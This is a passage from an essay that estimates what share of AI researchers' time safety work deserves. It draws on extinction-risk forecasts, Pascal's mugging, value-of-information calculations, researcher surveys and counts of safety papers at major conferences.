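Hanson repeated the case in June 2022 in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, which opens by noting that others in the debate had not engaged with him for years. A commenter on *Linkpost: Robin Hanson, Why not wait on AI risk?* explains why one of them felt little motivation to engage. In the commenter's view, Hanson offers his own argument for safety instead of finding the faulty premise in the arguments for risk. Paul Christiano, for instance, expects fairly gradual progress and is still worried. The objection is fair, because slow change can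 also be dangerous if economic pressure prevents anyone from stopping the deployment of AI.

The strongest reply today is that forecasts have changed. In the summer of 2022, Grace found that AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2059. By December 2024, that date had moved to 2042. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

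Both of Hanson's statements predate ChatGPT, so they don't show what he thinks of the systems of 2026. But his criteria justify more effort now than they did in 2019. Researchers have real systems to study, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the kind of concrete sign he expected before it was too late. The year 2042 is 16 years away, not much longer than it takes to train a generation of researchers. Waiting is still consistent with the view that AI is a century away.

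### Tiny probabilities and unlimited stakes

If L has no upper limit, the formula can justify almost any allocation. A one-in-a-trillion risk gets 91% of the field's time if Lk/a is ten trillion, and someone who counts every person who might ever live can reach a figure that large. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises a reward so vast that the victim should apparently hand over the money, however unlikely the mugger is to pay.

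The usual reply is that 1% is not a tiny probability, and that people often act on smaller ones. Someone with a chronic illness might reasonably go to hospital if a new symptom has a 2% chance of being an emergency, but stay at home to avoid a four-hour wait if the chance is 0.5%.

This reply works for the many AI researchers who put the risk at 1% or more. It doesn't help someone who puts it at 1 in 30 million, or the superforecasters in the tournament, whose median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%. Even if the risk is large, one person considering a career has only a small chance of preventing the catastrophe. If 1,000 researchers together reduce the risk by one percentage point, each has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it. Someone planning for a whole field can ignore this, because the field's combined effect is what matters. An individual who refuses to act on such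 odds would also have to reconsider voting, since a single vote is very unlikely to decide an election.

A planner can avoid Pascal's mugging by limiting the loss L, for example by counting only people alive today or by capping L at some multiple of the worst disaster on record. The share of effort then stays proportional to the probability when the risk is small, so a one in a trillion risk gets almost nothing. This is better than ignoring every probability below some cut-off, because a cut-off of 0.1% would dismiss a hundred separate risks of 0.01% that add up to about 1%.

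Other critics reject the extinction estimates themselves. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND, thinks they are "better understood as prophecies" than as forecasts, because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes him and describes his earlier work with colleagues on three possible routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule extinction out, but they found that each route required human action and faced serious obstacles.

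Untestable assumptions are a good reason to distrust any particular number, but they don't show that the right share is zero, because choosing zero also relies on a judgement about the risk. Vermeer's work supports efforts to strengthen the obstacles. For example, making dangerous pathogens harder to produce would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened anyone.

Many estimates of small risks could also be off by more than the estimate itself. Someone who says 1.5% could easily be wrong by two percentage points. This matters less if the errors are balanced. If the true figure is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2.5%, the average is still 1.5%, and the best share is 7%, the same as if the risk were known to be 1.5%.

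The errors may well skew upward. For values near zero, errors tend to push estimates up, and the estimates that reach a funder have usually been through a selection. If 100 teams each roughly guess how much good their project would do, and the funder picks the highest guess, that guess is probably too high. A cautious funder might halve any such figure, and halving 1.5% reduces the share from 7% to 3.6%.

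The choice of average matters even more when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. If 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% all seem equally likely, their mean is 2.8%, which justifies 12% of the field's time, while their geometric mean is 0.3%, which justifies only 1.6%. A planner who wants to minimise the expected loss should use the mean. But more than nine-tenths of the mean comes from the 10% possibility, so it is worth checking whether 10% is really as likely as the other values.

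### When research is worth more than action

The value of information is how much better a decision is likely to be if the planner learns something before making it. Suppose a planner thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The mean is about 5%, so without further information the best share is 20%. With the truth in hand, it would be either 0.5% or 33%. Writing r for pLk/a, the value of the best allocation, in units of a, is

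V(r) = r·ln(r) − (1 + r)·ln(1 + r)

The average of V over the two possibilities is −0.493, while the 20% compromise gives −0.630. Both values are negative because the logarithm of a share is negative, and only the difference of 0.136 matters. Losing about 10% of the field's working time would lower V by the same amount, so the planner should be willing to give up as much as a tenth of everyone's time to learn which figure is right.

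If the two possibilities are 0.01% and 0.1%, the same calculation gives only about 0.1% of the field's time to research into the size of the risk. But the compromise allocation to risk work is just 0.27%, so this research could still reasonably get a sizeable part of the total time given to the risk.

These are upper limits because they assume research that settles the question completely. No available research comes close to doing that, since even the best questions from the conditional trees study and the institute's project on AI disagreements were expected to settle very little. Planners may learn more from research on k. A team can test within a year or two whether a method for supervising AI works on current systems, though it may fail on more capable ones.

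Further research on a risk is worth more than action only when its result could change how much effort the risk gets and would arrive in time. If a field gives a risk 1% of its time and every plausible estimate justifies at least 5%, the field should add people first and refine the estimate later. If the justified share could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 30%, and moving people is slow and expensive, it makes sense to study the risk first. Research and action also overlap, since people who try to make AI safer learn how hard it is.

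### What researchers want

In surveys, researchers have fairly consistently wanted more work on safety. Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents to the December 2024 AI Impacts survey supported more or much more AI safety research. Grace and colleagues also found broad agreement on this in 2023. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, 68% thought that AI safety, broadly defined, should have a higher priority.

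Hanson has warned against taking such calls at face value, because people in most research areas ask for more money for their own area. His warning is sensible but applies less here, since most of these respondents don't work on safety.

Researchers can support more safety research without supporting a slowdown. Asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% of the 2024 respondents chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. More safety research requires no personal sacrifice from most researchers, while a slowdown could affect their own work.

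If experts say only that safety work deserves more effort, a planner can't tell what share they think it should get. If the field doubled its safety work, the same experts might be satisfied, or they might still ask for more. A better survey would tell respondents the current share and ask what it should be.

The 2022 tournament came closer to this. Its organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among several existential risks, and then the time of 100 new researchers. They also asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. They asked all three questions before and after the tournament. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share in every case but one. After the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest.

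This may seem odd because superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, at 4% compared with 2.13%. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. In the model, an extra hour on a risk is worth pLk/y, so its value falls as more people work on that risk. If the two catastrophes were equally bad and equally preventable, an extra hour would do more good on AI if more than 1.9 times as many people worked on nuclear risk as on AI risk. In the $50 billion question, nobody is working on either risk, so AI loses this advantage. Superforecasters also thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, which is another reason to favour AI when the money is for preventing extinction.

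People who work on AI safety can also consider a risk large without wanting more spent on it. Respondents to the survey for the 2026 Summit on Existential Security saw a far higher risk than most AI researchers do, yet on average they leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because of those who expected AGI later. They wanted significantly more spending on advocacy, policy and governance. Summit attendees also broadly agreed that talent was the main constraint on AI safety, so extra money alone might achieve little.

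### How much AI research is about safety

The easiest way to estimate the current share is to count papers. Of the 11,979 papers accepted in 2026 at ICLR and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, 999 (8.3%) were about AI safety, according to a language model that classified each paper by its title and abstract. Across ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the share was 0.3% in 2019 and 4.2% in 2024.

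The share of researchers who wanted more safety work hardly changed while the share of papers about safety grew quickly. In 2019, 68% wanted more, and nine of 2,701 papers were about safety. By 2024, 72% wanted more, and 370 of 8,905 papers were about safety. Researchers may have become more worried as AI improved, or they may not know how much safety research there is.

The 8.3% covers a wide range of work. Interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models, accounts for 28% of the safety papers since 2019. Many other papers are about training models to behave as intended or defending them against malicious inputs, which companies would want even if there were no risk of catastrophe. Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers are about control, meaning ways to stay safe even if a model is trying to cause harm, and three are about biological risks. A narrower count would include only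 papers linked to a known safety organisation or funder. There were at least 150 of those in 2026, about 1.3% of all papers.

A planner can also use the model in reverse, to find the probability that would justify a given share. With Lk/a at 5, giving safety 8.3% of the field's time is right for a risk of 1.8%, and giving it 1.3% is right for a risk of about 0.25%. The tournament's AI experts gave a 5% probability of a catastrophe by 2050, which would justify giving safety 20% of the field's time. But papers are a poor measure of working time, especially at the frontier companies, which publish less and less of their research. To compare a desired share with the real one, a planner would need those companies to report how many of their researchers' hours go to safety.
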